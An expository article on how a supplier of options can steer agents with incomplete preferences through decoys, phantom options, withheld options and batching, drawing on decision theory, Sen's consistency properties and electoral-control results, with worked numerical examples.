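# Agenda and Menu Manipulation of Agents with Incomplete Preferences

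## Agents that cannot rank every pair of options

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor judges them equally good. A person can be unable to rank two careers in this way, and so can a purchasing program that compares products on cost and quality but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. The agent still has to end up with some option, and which one can depend on the options it is offered (the menu) and on the order and grouping in which they arrive (the agenda), even if its preferences never change. Agenda and menu manipulation is the deliberate use of that dependence by whoever supplies the options.

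Standard economic theory rules out such gaps with its completeness axiom, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1962 remark that this axiom is "perhaps the most questionable" in utility theory. Aumann doubted both that it describes real life and that rationality requires it. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, gives an everyday reason for the doubt. Different goods provide different kinds of benefit rather than different amounts of a single one, so a person can have conflicting judgments about a trade without having made a mistake.

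### Incomparable or equally good?

The notation x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". The agent strictly prefers x to y if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. It is indifferent between x and y if both hold. If neither holds, x and y are incomparable.

An observer who sees one choice between two options cannot tell indifference from incomparability. Slightly improving one option reveals the difference. An indifferent agent should prefer the improved option, however small the improvement. For example, a person who does not care which of two ten-pound notes to take will take either note plus a penny over the other. If the options are incomparable, the agent prefers the improved option to its original version but still does not prefer it to the other option.

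The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, trace this argument, as applied to preferences, back to at least 1958, when R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ruth Chang gave it its current name, the Small Improvement Argument.

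Philosophers disagree about how much the argument proves. Perhaps one career is better and the chooser doesn't know enough to see it. Or perhaps "better" is a vague word, like "bald", with borderline cases in which the question has no determinate answer. Both objections are about the nature of value, and they matter much less for an agent whose preferences come from an explicit rule, because anyone can apply the rule to the two options and find that it ranks neither above the other.

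### Unanimity among several evaluators

One such rule is unanimity, which economists also call a Pareto rule. The agent has several evaluators, which may be models, goals or criteria, and each evaluator i gives every option x a score u_i(x). Then

x beats y if and only if u_i(x) > u_i(y) for every evaluator i.

Suppose an agent has two evaluators and five options. Its default S, which it keeps if it accepts no offer, scores (3,3). Option A scores (9,5) and option B scores (5,9). A−, a slightly worse version of A, scores (8,4), and E, an extreme option, scores (12,1).

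| | A (9,5) | B (5,9) | A− (8,4) | E (12,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S (3,3)** | A beats S | B beats S | A− beats S | incomparable |
| **A (9,5)** | | incomparable | A beats A− | incomparable |
| **B (5,9)** | | | incomparable | incomparable |
| **A− (8,4)** | | | | incomparable |

The rule ranks four of the ten pairs and leaves six unranked. It also gives the expected result on the small-improvement test. A− and B are incomparable. Adding one point to both of A−'s scores produces A, which beats A− but still does not beat B, because the second evaluator gives B a 9 and A a 5. If A− and B were equally good, A would have to beat B.

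E's column shows how strict the rule is. Even if the first evaluator gave E a score of a million, E would not beat S as long as the second evaluator scored it below 3. Lederman discusses a consumer with similarly structured preferences, who wants more apples and more oranges but cannot rank the status quo against a trade that gains four apples and loses two oranges. Lederman grants that, for many applications, it is implausible that every trade-off makes the options incomparable. Most people who defend incomplete preferences expect a large enough gain on one side to outweigh a loss on the other.

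The rule can accommodate this, because an evaluator need not stand for a single attribute. It can be a complete way of trading attributes off, with the evaluators disagreeing only about the rate. The best-known model of this kind is due to the economist Truman Bewley, who proposed it in 1986 for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the agent does not know the probabilities themselves. Bewley's agent has one utility function and a whole set of probability estimates, or priors. Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, write the condition as follows: the agent weakly prefers plan c to plan d if and only if

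E_Q[U(c)] ≥ E_Q[U(d)] for every prior Q in the set,

and the preference is strict if the inequality is also strict for at least one prior. This is slightly more permissive than demanding a strictly higher score from every evaluator. The two versions agree whenever no evaluator gives two options the same score, as in the table.

The table's numbers fit Bewley's model. Suppose that the payoffs depend only on whether some event happens, and that the agent's estimates of its probability are 3/4 and 1/4. S pays 3 in either case. A pays 11 if the event happens and 3 if it does not, while B pays 3 and 11. A's expected payoff is then 9 on the high estimate and 5 on the low one, and B's is 5 and 9. E is a gamble that pays 17.5 if the event happens and loses 4.5 otherwise, so its expected payoffs are 12 and 1. Including every probability between 1/4 and 3/4 leaves the agent's rankings the same, because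 expected payoff is linear in the probability. E does better than S when the probability is above about 0.34 and worse when it is below, so the agent cannot rank E and S.

In this version, a large gain can make up for a loss. If E's prize is raised from 17.5 to 30, its expected payoff is above 4 on every estimate, so E now beats S even though it still loses 4.5 if the event doesn't happen.

Bewley added an assumption known as inertia: the agent leaves its current option only for one that is better on every estimate. Without it, as *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) explains, an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of inconsistent decisions. But inertia also has drawbacks. Dana and Riedel model traders who could insure one another against an uncertain event. If the range of estimates is wide enough, each trader's uncertain holdings look better than full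 insurance on at least one optimistic estimate, and in some equilibria nobody insures against the uncertainty at all.

### Three rules for choosing

Inertia is one of several ways to get from incomplete preferences to a choice. An agent may instead pick any unbeaten option, that is, any option that nothing else on the menu beats (a "maximal" or "undominated" option in the literature). Or it may follow the strict-dominance rule and act only if one option beats everything else on the menu, keeping its default otherwise. With S as the default, the three rules give these results:

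| Menu | Any unbeaten option | Strict-dominance rule | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A | A | A | A |
| S, E | S or E | S | S |
| S, A, B | A or B | S | A or B |
| S, A, E | A or E | S | A |

The three rules give different results on the last menu. No option beats A or E, so an agent that accepts any unbeaten option may take either. Under strict dominance, the agent keeps S, the option it already has, because A does not beat E. Under inertia, it compares each option with S and moves to A, because A beats S and E does not.

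People's choices partly fit these rules. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) reports an experiment in which 282 subjects chose from 50 menus of gift-card pairs and could select several options at once. Some could also defer the choice at a small cost. Ordinary utility maximisation best matched 35% of subjects. Another 21% fitted one of two models with incomplete preferences, in which people choose any undominated option or choose only when one option dominates. The remaining 44% fitted none of the three models well. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues also let some subjects pay a little to defer, and found that the dominance model explained those subjects' choices and deferrals better than rational choice did. Gift cards are familiar and the stakes are small, so incomplete preferences are plausibly more common in harder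 decisions, but these experiments cannot settle that.

### Preference and implementation

On the menu S, A, B, the agent's preferences eliminate S but do not decide between A and B. Both are permissible, and the agent can take only one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) warn in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that the agent will decide anyway, and that if the theory does not describe this decision, a very well-reasoned ranking may have little to do with what the agent does. They compare this to a criminal trial, where the court often cannot establish guilt or innocence and returns a default verdict of "not guilty".

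Their own proposal is a second, complete ranking that orders options by their worst case, the lowest expected utility that any prior gives them. In the running example, the lowest scores are 5 for A, 5 for B, 4 for A−, 3 for S and 1 for E. E ranks last, but A and B tie, so the agent still has to pick between them.

In *Choices without preferences*, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025) divide the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how an agent ranks options, and what they call implementation theory, which covers the policies by which it acts when it cannot rank them. They argue that two kinds of policy implement incomplete preferences well. Under a conservative policy, the agent keeps what it has unless its preferences call for a change. Under a coherently arbitrary policy, the agent makes its first pick for no particular reason and then treats it as a precedent.

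The choice of policy matters because arbitrary picks can add up to a loss. An agent that tosses a coin over every incomparable trade may swap A for B and then B for A−, ending with something worse than A (the pattern behind the "money pump"). The supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* reports a simulation of such losses. Two agents with identical preferences each hold two goods. The goods have two attributes, and one good is better than another only if it dominates on those attributes, so the set-up is close to the unanimity rule above. Over 50 rounds both agents receive the same random offers to trade, and they differ only in how they handle incomparable options. In a million runs, the agent that kept the status quo often finished with a bundle that dominated the coin-tosser's, while the reverse happened in 0.24% of runs. An agent that followed its own precedents did marginally better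 still, dominating the status-quo keeper in 0.34% of runs and never being worse. But when each precedent had a 10% chance of being forgotten every round, the status-quo keeper came out well ahead.

These simulations used random offers, which are a much easier test than offers from someone with a stake in the result. Still, the simulations support Mandler's (2025) view in *The Rationality of Choice* that agents can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo until an unambiguously better offer arrives.

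Some evidence suggests that people do behave conservatively. The same supplement describes a study in which 464 students put a price on a university mug. Those who imagined owning it would sell it for more than $11.23 on average, while those who imagined buying it would pay up to $7.02. Psychologists usually attribute this gap, known as the endowment effect, to loss aversion. But there was also a gap among students who imagined choosing between the mug and cash, with nothing to lose. They would take the cash if the amount was above $9.50 and the mug if it was below $7.36. Loss aversion alone does not explain both gaps, but a range of prices at which people are reluctant to commit either way would.

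### What a supplier of options can do

If an agent ranks all options on a single scale without ties, a supplier has little room to manipulate the agent's choice. A new option either becomes the agent's choice or makes no difference, and removing an option the agent would have rejected changes nothing. Neither statement holds in general when the agent cannot rank some pairs of options.

Adding an option can change an agent's choice even if the agent doesn't take the new option. When the menu contains only S and A, an agent following the strict-dominance rule takes A, but if E is added, it keeps S. A− can act as a decoy, tipping the choice between A and B for an agent whose tie-breaker responds to it. Withholding an option can also change the choice. The strict-dominance agent keeps S when it sees both A and B, so a supplier who wants to sell A need only hide B.

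Under inertia, an agent's choice depends on the order in which it hears about its options. An agent that starts at S and hears about A first will take A and then refuse B, but if it hears about B first, it will end up with B. Bundling also affects what the agent accepts. Suppose Lederman's consumer follows inertia and is offered four apples for two oranges, and four oranges for two apples. The consumer turns down each trade when it is offered separately, but accepts the two as a package, which leaves the consumer with two more of each fruit. Bundling benefits the consumer in this case, but ordering and bundling also work for a supplier with other aims.

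Software agents are unusually exposed to this because they often see only the options another party returns. A shopping agent chooses among a marketplace's listings, a coding agent among the packages a search tool finds, and a negotiating agent among its counterpart's proposals. A supplier who can query the same program many times may also be able to work out its default and tie-breaker by trial and error, then build the menu around them. Requiring several evaluators to agree is a sensible precaution. If the first evaluator's 12 for E is a mistake, the second evaluator's 1 prevents E from beating the default. But the same requirement leaves A and B unranked, so a supplier who cannot get E past the second evaluator may still be able to determine whether the agent chooses A or B.

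## Adding and removing options when any unbeaten option may be chosen

The plainest of the three rules lets the agent take any unbeaten option. If C(M) stands for the set of unbeaten options on a menu M, then

C(M) = {x in M : no y in M beats x}.

The agent finds every option in C(M) acceptable and picks one by some further means. The table shows how C(M) changes when a supplier alters the running example's menu of S, A and B. The new option B+ scores (6,10), so it beats B and S but not A.

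| Menu | Unbeaten options |
|---|---|
| S, A, B | A, B |
| S, A, B, A− | A, B |
| S, A | A |
| S, A, B, B+ | A, B+ |

Adding A− has no effect, because A beats it, unless a tie-breaker responds to A−. Withholding B leaves A as the only acceptable option. Adding B+ eliminates B, but A remains acceptable because the first evaluator gives A a 9 and B+ only a 6.

### Sen's properties α, β and γ

The economist Amartya Sen formulated three consistency properties that separate the general effects from the accidental ones. For any menus M and N:

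- α: if x ∈ C(M) and x ∈ N ⊆ M, then x ∈ C(N). An acceptable option stays acceptable when the supplier removes other options.
- β: if x, y ∈ C(N), N ⊆ M and x ∈ C(M), then y ∈ C(M). If two options are both acceptable, adding more options eliminates both of them or neither.
- γ: if x ∈ C(M) and x ∈ C(N), then x ∈ C(M ∪ N). An option that is acceptable on each of two menus is also acceptable on the combined menu.

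The unbeaten-option rule satisfies α, because if nothing on M beats x, nothing on a subset of M does. It satisfies γ, because anything on the combined menu that beats x must come from M or N. But it fails β, because A and B are both acceptable on {A, B}, and adding B+ eliminates only B. This is the small-improvement test applied to menus. If A and B were equally good, B+ would eliminate both.

*Theory Choice_Functions*, a collection of proofs for the proof-checking program Isabelle, explains α in the form useful to a supplier: an option that the agent rejects from one menu stays rejected when more options are added. So no addition can make A− acceptable while A is still available. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, describe a diner who violates α by choosing apple pie over brownies, then switching to brownies on learning that there is also chocolate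 mousse.

They also repeat Sen's warning that such a switch need not be irrational. For example, a guest may refuse the largest slice of cake out of modesty, so the guest's choice depends on how big the other slices are. The proof of α above assumes that each evaluator gives an option the same score whatever else is on the menu. If an evaluator graded options relative to one another, the proof would no longer guarantee α.

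Suppose instead that an agent follows a rule that lacks γ, accepting any option that is the favourite of at least one evaluator. It accepts both options from {A, B} and both from {A, E}, but only B and E from {A, B, E}, because E is now the first evaluator's favourite and B is the second's. A supplier can therefore eliminate A by adding E to {A, B}, even though E does not beat A. Moulin's *Choice functions over a finite set* (1985) calls rules of this kind pseudo-rationalisable. Under the unbeaten-option rule, the supplier can eliminate A by adding an option only if that option beats A.

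The properties α and γ characterise this rule. If an agent's acceptable sets satisfy both on every finite menu, then the agent is choosing the unbeaten options under some acyclic relation, meaning one without loops such as x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. *Partially Dominant Choice* (Gerasimou 2015) credits this result to Sen, Schwartz and Moulin. If the sets satisfy α and β instead, the agent must have a complete ranking. Gerasimou's own version replaces α with the weaker requirement that an agent who accepts only x from the pair {x, y} never accepts y from a menu that contains x.

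In both versions, the agent's choices from pairs determine which options it would accept from any menu. A supplier who can query the agent therefore needs to learn only which members of each pair the agent would accept, and five options make ten pairs. If the supplier sees only a single pick each time, it has to repeat the queries to tell a strict preference from a random choice between two acceptable options.

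### Removing an option the agent would have rejected

Even when the relation is acyclic, removing an option that the agent would reject can make another option acceptable. Brandt and Harrenstein give an example with three options in which a beats c and c beats b, but neither a nor b beats the other. The agent accepts only a from the full menu, but if the supplier removes c, b also becomes acceptable. An agent that relies on a record of head-to-head tests could be in this position if nobody had tested a against b.

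The unanimity relation rules this out because it is transitive. If every evaluator scores a above c and c above b, then every evaluator scores a above b. On a finite menu, this means that every rejected option is beaten by some unbeaten option. If y is rejected, some option beats it. If that option is also rejected, another option beats it, and so on. This chain cannot loop, because transitivity would then make an option beat itself. Since the menu is finite, the chain must therefore end at an unbeaten option, which beats y by transitivity.

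Removing options therefore changes the acceptable set only when the supplier removes an acceptable one, such as B.

By the same argument, whenever new options eliminate an old one, at least one of the new options is unbeaten. A supplier who adds B+ to eliminate B must therefore accept that the agent may choose B+.

### Phantom options

The supplier can steer the agent to A by withdrawing B+ before the agent can take it. Suppose the agent sees S, A, B and B+, discards S and B, and shortlists A and B+. The supplier then announces that B+ is out of stock. Only A is left on the shortlist, so the agent takes A. Yet the options actually available were S, A and B, and C({S, A, B}) = {A, B}, so the agent could also have chosen B. B+ acted as a phantom option, one that affects the choice although the agent cannot have it.

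C gives the correct answer for each menu, but the agent discarded B for a reason that no longer applies and never reconsidered it.

Phantoms are also easy to design. As long as the evaluators disagree about A and B, a small enough improvement on all of B's scores produces an option that beats B but not A. If A has several rivals, the supplier can advertise a slightly improved version of each and then withdraw them all. The supplier can therefore steer the agent to any unbeaten option.

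Property α limits what a supplier can do with phantoms. Any option that is unbeaten with them on the menu is also unbeaten without them, so the supplier cannot use them to sell A− while A is available. But it can use them to empty the shortlist. A phantom that scores (10,10) beats S, A and B, so the agent discards all three and has nothing left when the supplier withdraws the phantom. If the agent then falls back on its default, it keeps S, even though A and B both beat S. An agent avoids both problems if it keeps discarded options available and reapplies the rule whenever the menu changes.

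### Splitting a menu into batches

A supplier can also keep the same options but change the order in which the agent examines them. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, distinguishes an agenda's content, the options on it, from its structure, which governs that order. Vannucci notes that with transitive preferences the structure doesn't affect the choice, though manipulating the content still can. With incomplete preferences, the structure still doesn't affect which options are acceptable, but it can affect which of them the agent picks if it has to choose as it goes along.

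The relevant property is path independence, to which the economist Charles Plott devoted *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice* (1973):

C(M ∪ N) = C(C(M) ∪ N).

Path independence means that the agent can cut M down to its unbeaten options before it sees N and still end up with the same acceptable set as if it had seen everything at once. Brandt and Harrenstein report that this is equivalent to α together with a condition named after Mark Aizerman, under which no new option becomes acceptable if the supplier removes only rejected ones. α ensures that the agent doesn't drop an option that would have survived the full menu, while Aizerman's condition ensures that it doesn't end up with one that the full menu would have eliminated. The example with a, b and c violates Aizerman's condition. If a and c arrive first, the agent drops c, and when b arrives there is nothing left to beat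 it.

The unanimity rule satisfies both conditions. When the agent drops an option from the first batch, it keeps another that beats it. By transitivity, the kept option also beats everything that the dropped one would have eliminated later. But this requires the agent to carry all the remaining options forward. Suppose instead that it carries only one, picked at random with equal chances. The table gives the results for the same four options in three arrangements.

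| Arrangement | Agent that carries all survivors | Agent that carries one random pick |
|---|---|---|
| S, A, B, A− together | A or B | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| S, A−, B; then A | A or B | A 3/4, B 1/4 |
| S, A, B; then A− | A or B | A 1/2, B 1/4, A− 1/4 |

In the second arrangement, the agent first chooses A− half the time and then always switches to A. The other half of the time it first chooses B, and a coin toss then decides between B and A. The third arrangement is worse for the agent because it allows the money-pump pattern. Half the time the agent gives up A for B, and in half of those cases it then gives up B for A−.

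Arriving late improves an option's chance of being chosen even when every option is unbeaten. If A, B and E arrive together, each has a 1/3 chance. If E arrives after the agent has picked between A and B, E's chance is 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. In the extreme case, options arrive one at a time and the agent must accept or refuse each in turn.

### Near-copies and random picks

An agent that sees the whole menu at once can still be steered if it picks at random among the unbeaten options, because adding options changes the odds. When the menu is S, A and B, the agent picks A half the time. Suppose the supplier of A adds a near-copy, A′, which scores (8.9,5.1). The first evaluator slightly prefers A and the second slightly prefers A′, so neither beats the other, and A′ is also incomparable with B. There are now three unbeaten options, and the agent picks A or A′ with probability 2/3.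 With k such near-copies, all incomparable with one another, the probability is (k+1)/(k+2), so nine of them raise it to 10/11.

A− could not do this because both evaluators score it below A. A useful near-copy has to score slightly lower than the original with one evaluator and slightly higher with the other.

Under the strict version of unanimity, an option can go unbeaten even when it is plainly worse than another on the menu. In the running example, an option that scores (9,0) is plainly worse than A, but A does not beat it because the first evaluator gives both a 9. S and B, the other options on the basic menu, don't beat it either. Bewley's more permissive version would eliminate it, but an exact duplicate of A under another name survives both versions.

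If the agent picked an evaluator at random and chose that evaluator's favourite, A′ would lose its advantage, because A would still be the first evaluator's favourite. But E could then displace A altogether, as in the failure of γ above.

In elections where each voter votes for one candidate, near-copies usually have the opposite effect. Similar candidates split their supporters' votes, and both may lose to an opponent whom most of those supporters like less.

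### Control of the candidates in an election

Voting theorists have studied the same methods as "electoral control". In *How hard is it to control an election?* (1992), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick considered a chair who knows every voter's preferences and tries to make a favourite the sole winner by adding, removing or grouping candidates. In *Anyone but Him* (2005), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe studied the opposite aim, preventing a particular candidate from being the sole winner. A voting system is immune to a form of control if the chair can never succeed by that method. Here, the evaluators correspond to the voters and the supplier to the chair.

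Several immunity results depend on the property that an option that is the only unbeaten one on a menu remains so on every smaller menu that includes it. The unanimity rule has this property on any finite menu. Suppose x is the only unbeaten option on M. As shown above, each rejected option loses to some unbeaten option, which must be x, so x beats everything else on M. On any smaller menu that contains x, it still beats everything else, and by α nothing beats it, so x is again the only unbeaten option. This argument requires transitivity. In the example with a, b and c, a is the only unbeaten option until the supplier removes c, leaving b unbeaten too.

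Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick observed that this property makes it impossible to turn a candidate into the sole winner by adding others. Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that it also protects a sole winner when the chair deletes other candidates or holds preliminary rounds. These results also hold for the unanimity rule. The table includes the implications of path independence and gives an example wherever control is possible.

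| Supplier's method | Making an option the only unbeaten one | Stopping an option from being the only unbeaten one |
|---|---|---|
| Adding options | Impossible | Possible: add E to S, A |
| Withholding other options | Possible: withhold B from S, A, B | Impossible |
| Using batches, when the agent carries all survivors | Impossible | Impossible |
| Using batches, when the agent drops any batch without a sole winner | Possible: S, A, B, then A− | Impossible |

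In the last row, the agent finds that A and B are both unbeaten in the first batch, treats the comparison as inconclusive and drops all three options. A− then wins unopposed. Hemaspaandra and colleagues found the same contrast in approval voting, where each voter says yes or no to every candidate. A chair can use preliminary rounds to create a sole winner if tied candidates are all eliminated, but not if they all advance.

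The agent is immune to added options only if those options stay on the menu. The supplier can get around this immunity by adding the phantom B+, waiting for the agent to discard B, and then withdrawing B+, which leaves only A.

Withholding options is more powerful than adding them, and it is easy to plan. For x to be the only unbeaten option, it has to beat everything else that remains, so the supplier must withhold exactly the other options that x does not beat. Starting from S, A, B, A− and E, the supplier must withhold B and E to make A the only choice, and A, B and E to make A− the only choice. It cannot make E the only choice while the agent has its default, S, because E does not beat S.

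Under the unanimity rule, working this out takes one comparison per option. In plurality voting, where each voter backs one candidate, the corresponding problem of deleting a limited number of candidates is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Candidates who withdraw to change the result

Often no single party controls the menu, because each supplier decides only whether to offer its own product, much as a politician decides whether to stand for election. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, analysed elections in which the candidates care who wins. They call a voting procedure candidate stable if a losing candidate can never change the winner by dropping out.

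An example from their 1998 draft has three voters, who rank the candidates a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. They choose between a and b by majority, and the winner then faces c. Voters who think ahead see that c would defeat a in the final but lose to b, so the first vote is in effect between c and b, and b wins. If c drops out, a defeats b by two votes to one. If candidate c shares the third voter's preferences, c prefers a to b and so has a reason to leave.

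Their main theorem shows that the problem is general. With at least three candidates, a candidate-stable procedure must be dictatorial if it always returns one winner and elects any candidate whom every voter ranks first. Dictatorial here means that one voter's favourite wins, whether all the candidates run or one drops out.

This matters for an agent that follows the unbeaten-option rule and uses the evaluators' rankings and a fixed tie-breaker to pick one option. Suppose it picks the oldest unbeaten listing, and that B is older than A, which is older than B+. From S, A, B and B+, it picks A, because B+ beats B. If the supplier of B+ withdraws it, B becomes unbeaten again and the agent picks B. A firm that sells both B and B+ is therefore better off withdrawing B+, the better product, since otherwise it sells neither.

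The theorem covers only procedures that rely on the voters' rankings, so an agent can avoid its result by adding up its evaluators' scores instead. If the agent breaks ties by a fixed order, its pick never changes when a losing option is removed, and no evaluator dictates the result. But adding scores requires a common scale, and an agent with a common scale can rank every pair of options, so its preferences are no longer incomplete.

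*Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, by Eraslan and McLennan, extends the framework to procedures that return a set of winners. Withdrawing an option outside the set C(M) never changes the set, whereas the single pick can change when an unpicked option is withdrawn. In the example above, withdrawing B+ could bring B back only because B+ was acceptable.

Suppliers have less power when others can add the options they leave out. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2004), in *Equilibrium agenda formation*, let any voter propose any option, and assume that proposers anticipate what others will add later. If the voting rule always selects an efficient option from those proposed, and the order of proposals does not matter, the result is the same as if every option had been on the agenda from the start. But the proposers are the voters, who have a stake in finding good options, so the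 closest parallel is an agent whose evaluators can search for options that the supplier has left out. Rival suppliers might add the missing options for their own reasons, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

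## How decoys and extreme options break ties

Adding A− to a menu of S, A and B doesn't change which options are acceptable, but the agent must still take either A or B, and its preferences don't settle which. A− makes no difference if the agent tosses a coin or takes the older listing, but it can matter if the tie-breaker depends on the rest of the menu. The agent prefers A to A− but doesn't prefer B to A−, so if it is looking for a reason to pick A, it now has one, even though A− has no bearing on how A compares with B.

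Psychologists call this reason-based choice. As de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) describe it in *Reason-based choice*, people who have no single criterion for ranking their options tend to fall back on simple comparisons among the options in front of them. Experimenters have documented two results of this habit since the 1980s:

- The attraction effect: someone adds a decoy that only one of two rivals beats, and the agent becomes more likely to choose that rival. A− is such a decoy for A.
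- The compromise effect: someone adds an extreme option that neither rival beats, and the agent becomes more likely to choose the rival that is now in the middle. E does this for A. The first evaluator ranks the three options E, A, B and the second ranks them B, A, E.

Theorists usually model both effects as all or nothing. The agent accepts either A or B from the pair, but only A once the third option is added. The unbeaten-option rule cannot produce this pattern, because neither A− nor E beats B.

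### Four rules that respond to decoys

Gerasimou's partial dominance rule makes the smallest change. The agent accepts an unbeaten option only if it also beats something on the menu, unless no option beats any other, in which case every option is acceptable. The agent may therefore choose either A or B when they are the only options. If A− is added, only A is acceptable, because A beats A− and B beats nothing. If E is added instead, no option beats any other, so the agent may choose any of the three.

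The rule violates property γ but satisfies a weaker version. Under the weaker version, an option that is acceptable on several menus has to be acceptable on the combined menu only if it is the sole acceptable option on at least one of them. A is the sole acceptable option on {A, A−}, so it must be acceptable on {A, B, A−}. B is acceptable on {A, B} and {B, A−} but is not the sole acceptable option on either, so the agent may reject it on {A, B, A−}.

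In *Essays on behavioural economic theory*, Lombardi (2007) models an agent who compares options by what they beat. Let L(x) be the set of options on the menu that x beats. The agent first discards every beaten option. It then discards any remaining x if, for some other remaining option z, L(z) contains everything in L(x) and at least one more option. On {A, B, A−}, the agent discards A− because A beats it, then discards B because L(A) contains A− and L(B) is empty. On {A, B} and {A, B, E}, all the sets are empty, so the agent discards nothing.

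Any option that survives Lombardi's test also passes partial dominance. If anything on the menu beats anything else, at least one unbeaten option has a non-empty set, which eliminates every option whose set is empty. But an option can pass partial dominance and still fail Lombardi's test, and this matters when the default is on the menu.

Fallback bargaining treats the two evaluators as negotiators. De Clippel and Eliaz took it from the study of bargaining between people and applied it to one agent with two conflicting criteria. Let s_i(x) be the number of options on the menu that evaluator i ranks below x. The agent accepts

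argmax over x of min_i s_i(x),

which means the option, or options, whose lower count is highest. On {A, B} each option has one count of 1 and one of 0, so they tie. The larger menus give these counts:

| Menu | Option | s_1 | s_2 | Lower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A− | A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| | A− | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, E | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| | E | 2 | 0 | 0 |

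The name comes from an equivalent procedure in which each evaluator starts with a shortlist containing only its favourite option. In each round, both evaluators add their next-best option, until some option is on both lists. With A, B and E, one list starts with E and the other with B. Both evaluators add A in the next round, and the procedure stops because A is on both lists.

The fourth rule is the reference model of Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2015). Their agent has a utility function u that ranks every option, but some menus contain a reference point, such as a decoy, and the agent then maximises u only over the options that beat it. Reference points are inferred from the agent's choices instead of being fixed in advance, so any worked example has to assume one. Suppose that A− is the reference point whenever it is present, that menus without it have none, and that u is the sum of an option's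 two scores: 14 for A, 14 for B, 13 for E and 12 for A−. On {A, B, A−}, the agent must then choose A, because only A beats A−.

| Menu | Partial dominance | Lombardi's rule | Fallback bargaining | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| A, B, A− | A | A | A | A |
| A, B, E | A, B or E | A, B or E | A | A or B |

All four rules produce the attraction effect, but they differ in which agents it can affect. Under partial dominance, an agent that takes only B from the pair must prefer B to A, and no decoy will make it take A. In the reference model, a decoy can reverse a clear choice. If B scored (5,10), u would favour B by 15 to 14, but the agent would have to take A once A− became the reference. Gerasimou points out that most experiments cannot distinguish the two accounts, because they show each person only one of the menus.

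### Why only fallback bargaining favours the middle

Partial dominance and Lombardi's rule depend only on which options beat which. E beats nothing and nothing beats E, so neither rule can take into account that E is extreme or that A lies between E and B.

De Clippel and Eliaz show that the reference model cannot produce the compromise effect in an agent that would accept either option from every pair in {A, B, E}. To pick A alone from all three options, the agent would need B or E as its reference. But the same reference would make it pick A alone from {A, B} or from {A, E}, where it would accept either option.

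Knowing the full rankings is not enough either. Suppose the agent adds the two counts, as in the Borda rule. From {A, B, A−} it picks A, with 3 points against 2 and 1, but from {A, B, E} every option gets 2 points, so the decoy breaks the tie and the extreme option does not. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, find the same pattern in a probabilistic rule that averages an option's ranks, weighted by how much attention the agent pays to each attribute. Their rule yields the attraction effect but never the compromise effect. With equal steps between ranks, the middle option's weight is the average of the two extremes' weights, whatever the agent attends to, so it cannot exceed both. Fallback bargaining can favor the middle option because it uses only each option's worse count, which is low for extreme options.

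### Rival decoys

The supplier of B can respond by adding a decoy of its own. In Lombardi's example, someone chooses one of two digital cameras because it is cheaper and better than a third, but loses that reason when a fourth camera arrives that is similarly inferior to the other candidate. In the running example, let B− score (4,8), so that B beats it and A does not. The agent may then again choose either A or B from {A, B, A−, B−} under partial dominance, Lombardi's rule and fallback bargaining.

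Withholding B− would make A the only acceptable option again, even though the agent would never have taken B−. Property α therefore fails, and removing a rejected option can now change the acceptable set.

The rules give different results if A's supplier adds another decoy, scoring (7,3.5). A and B stay tied under partial dominance, which requires only that an option beat something, and under Lombardi's rule, because A still doesn't beat B−. But fallback bargaining compares counts, and A wins because its lower count rises to 2 while B's remains at 1. With m decoys for A and n for B, placed in the same way, the lower counts are m and n, so whichever supplier lists more decoys gets the sale. This is a serious weakness for a program that chooses from a marketplace where listings cost almost nothing.

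Decoys can also make an agent's choices cycle. Lombardi imagines an employee who eats at local restaurants on three successive days and cannot rank three lunches. Each day's menu offers two of them and an inferior version of one. The employee chooses lunch 1 over lunch 2, then 2 over 3, then 3 over 1. The employee never chooses a lunch they consider worse than another on the same menu, but a sequence of such menus can still do real harm.

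Suppose an agent holds A and treats it as one option among others. A supplier offers B and B−, and the agent swaps A for B. The supplier then offers A− together with the decoy that scores (7,3.5), and the agent swaps B for A−, which is worse than the A it started with. This happens every time under all three rules, whereas an agent that tosses coins makes the mistake only some of the time.

### When the default is on the menu

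So far the default S has been missing from the menus. Many agents always have it in view, as a shopping agent does if buying nothing is one of its options. Listing S changes the results:

| Menu | Partial dominance | Lombardi's rule | Fallback bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| S, A, B, A− | A or B | A | A |
| S, A, B, E | A or B | A or B | A |

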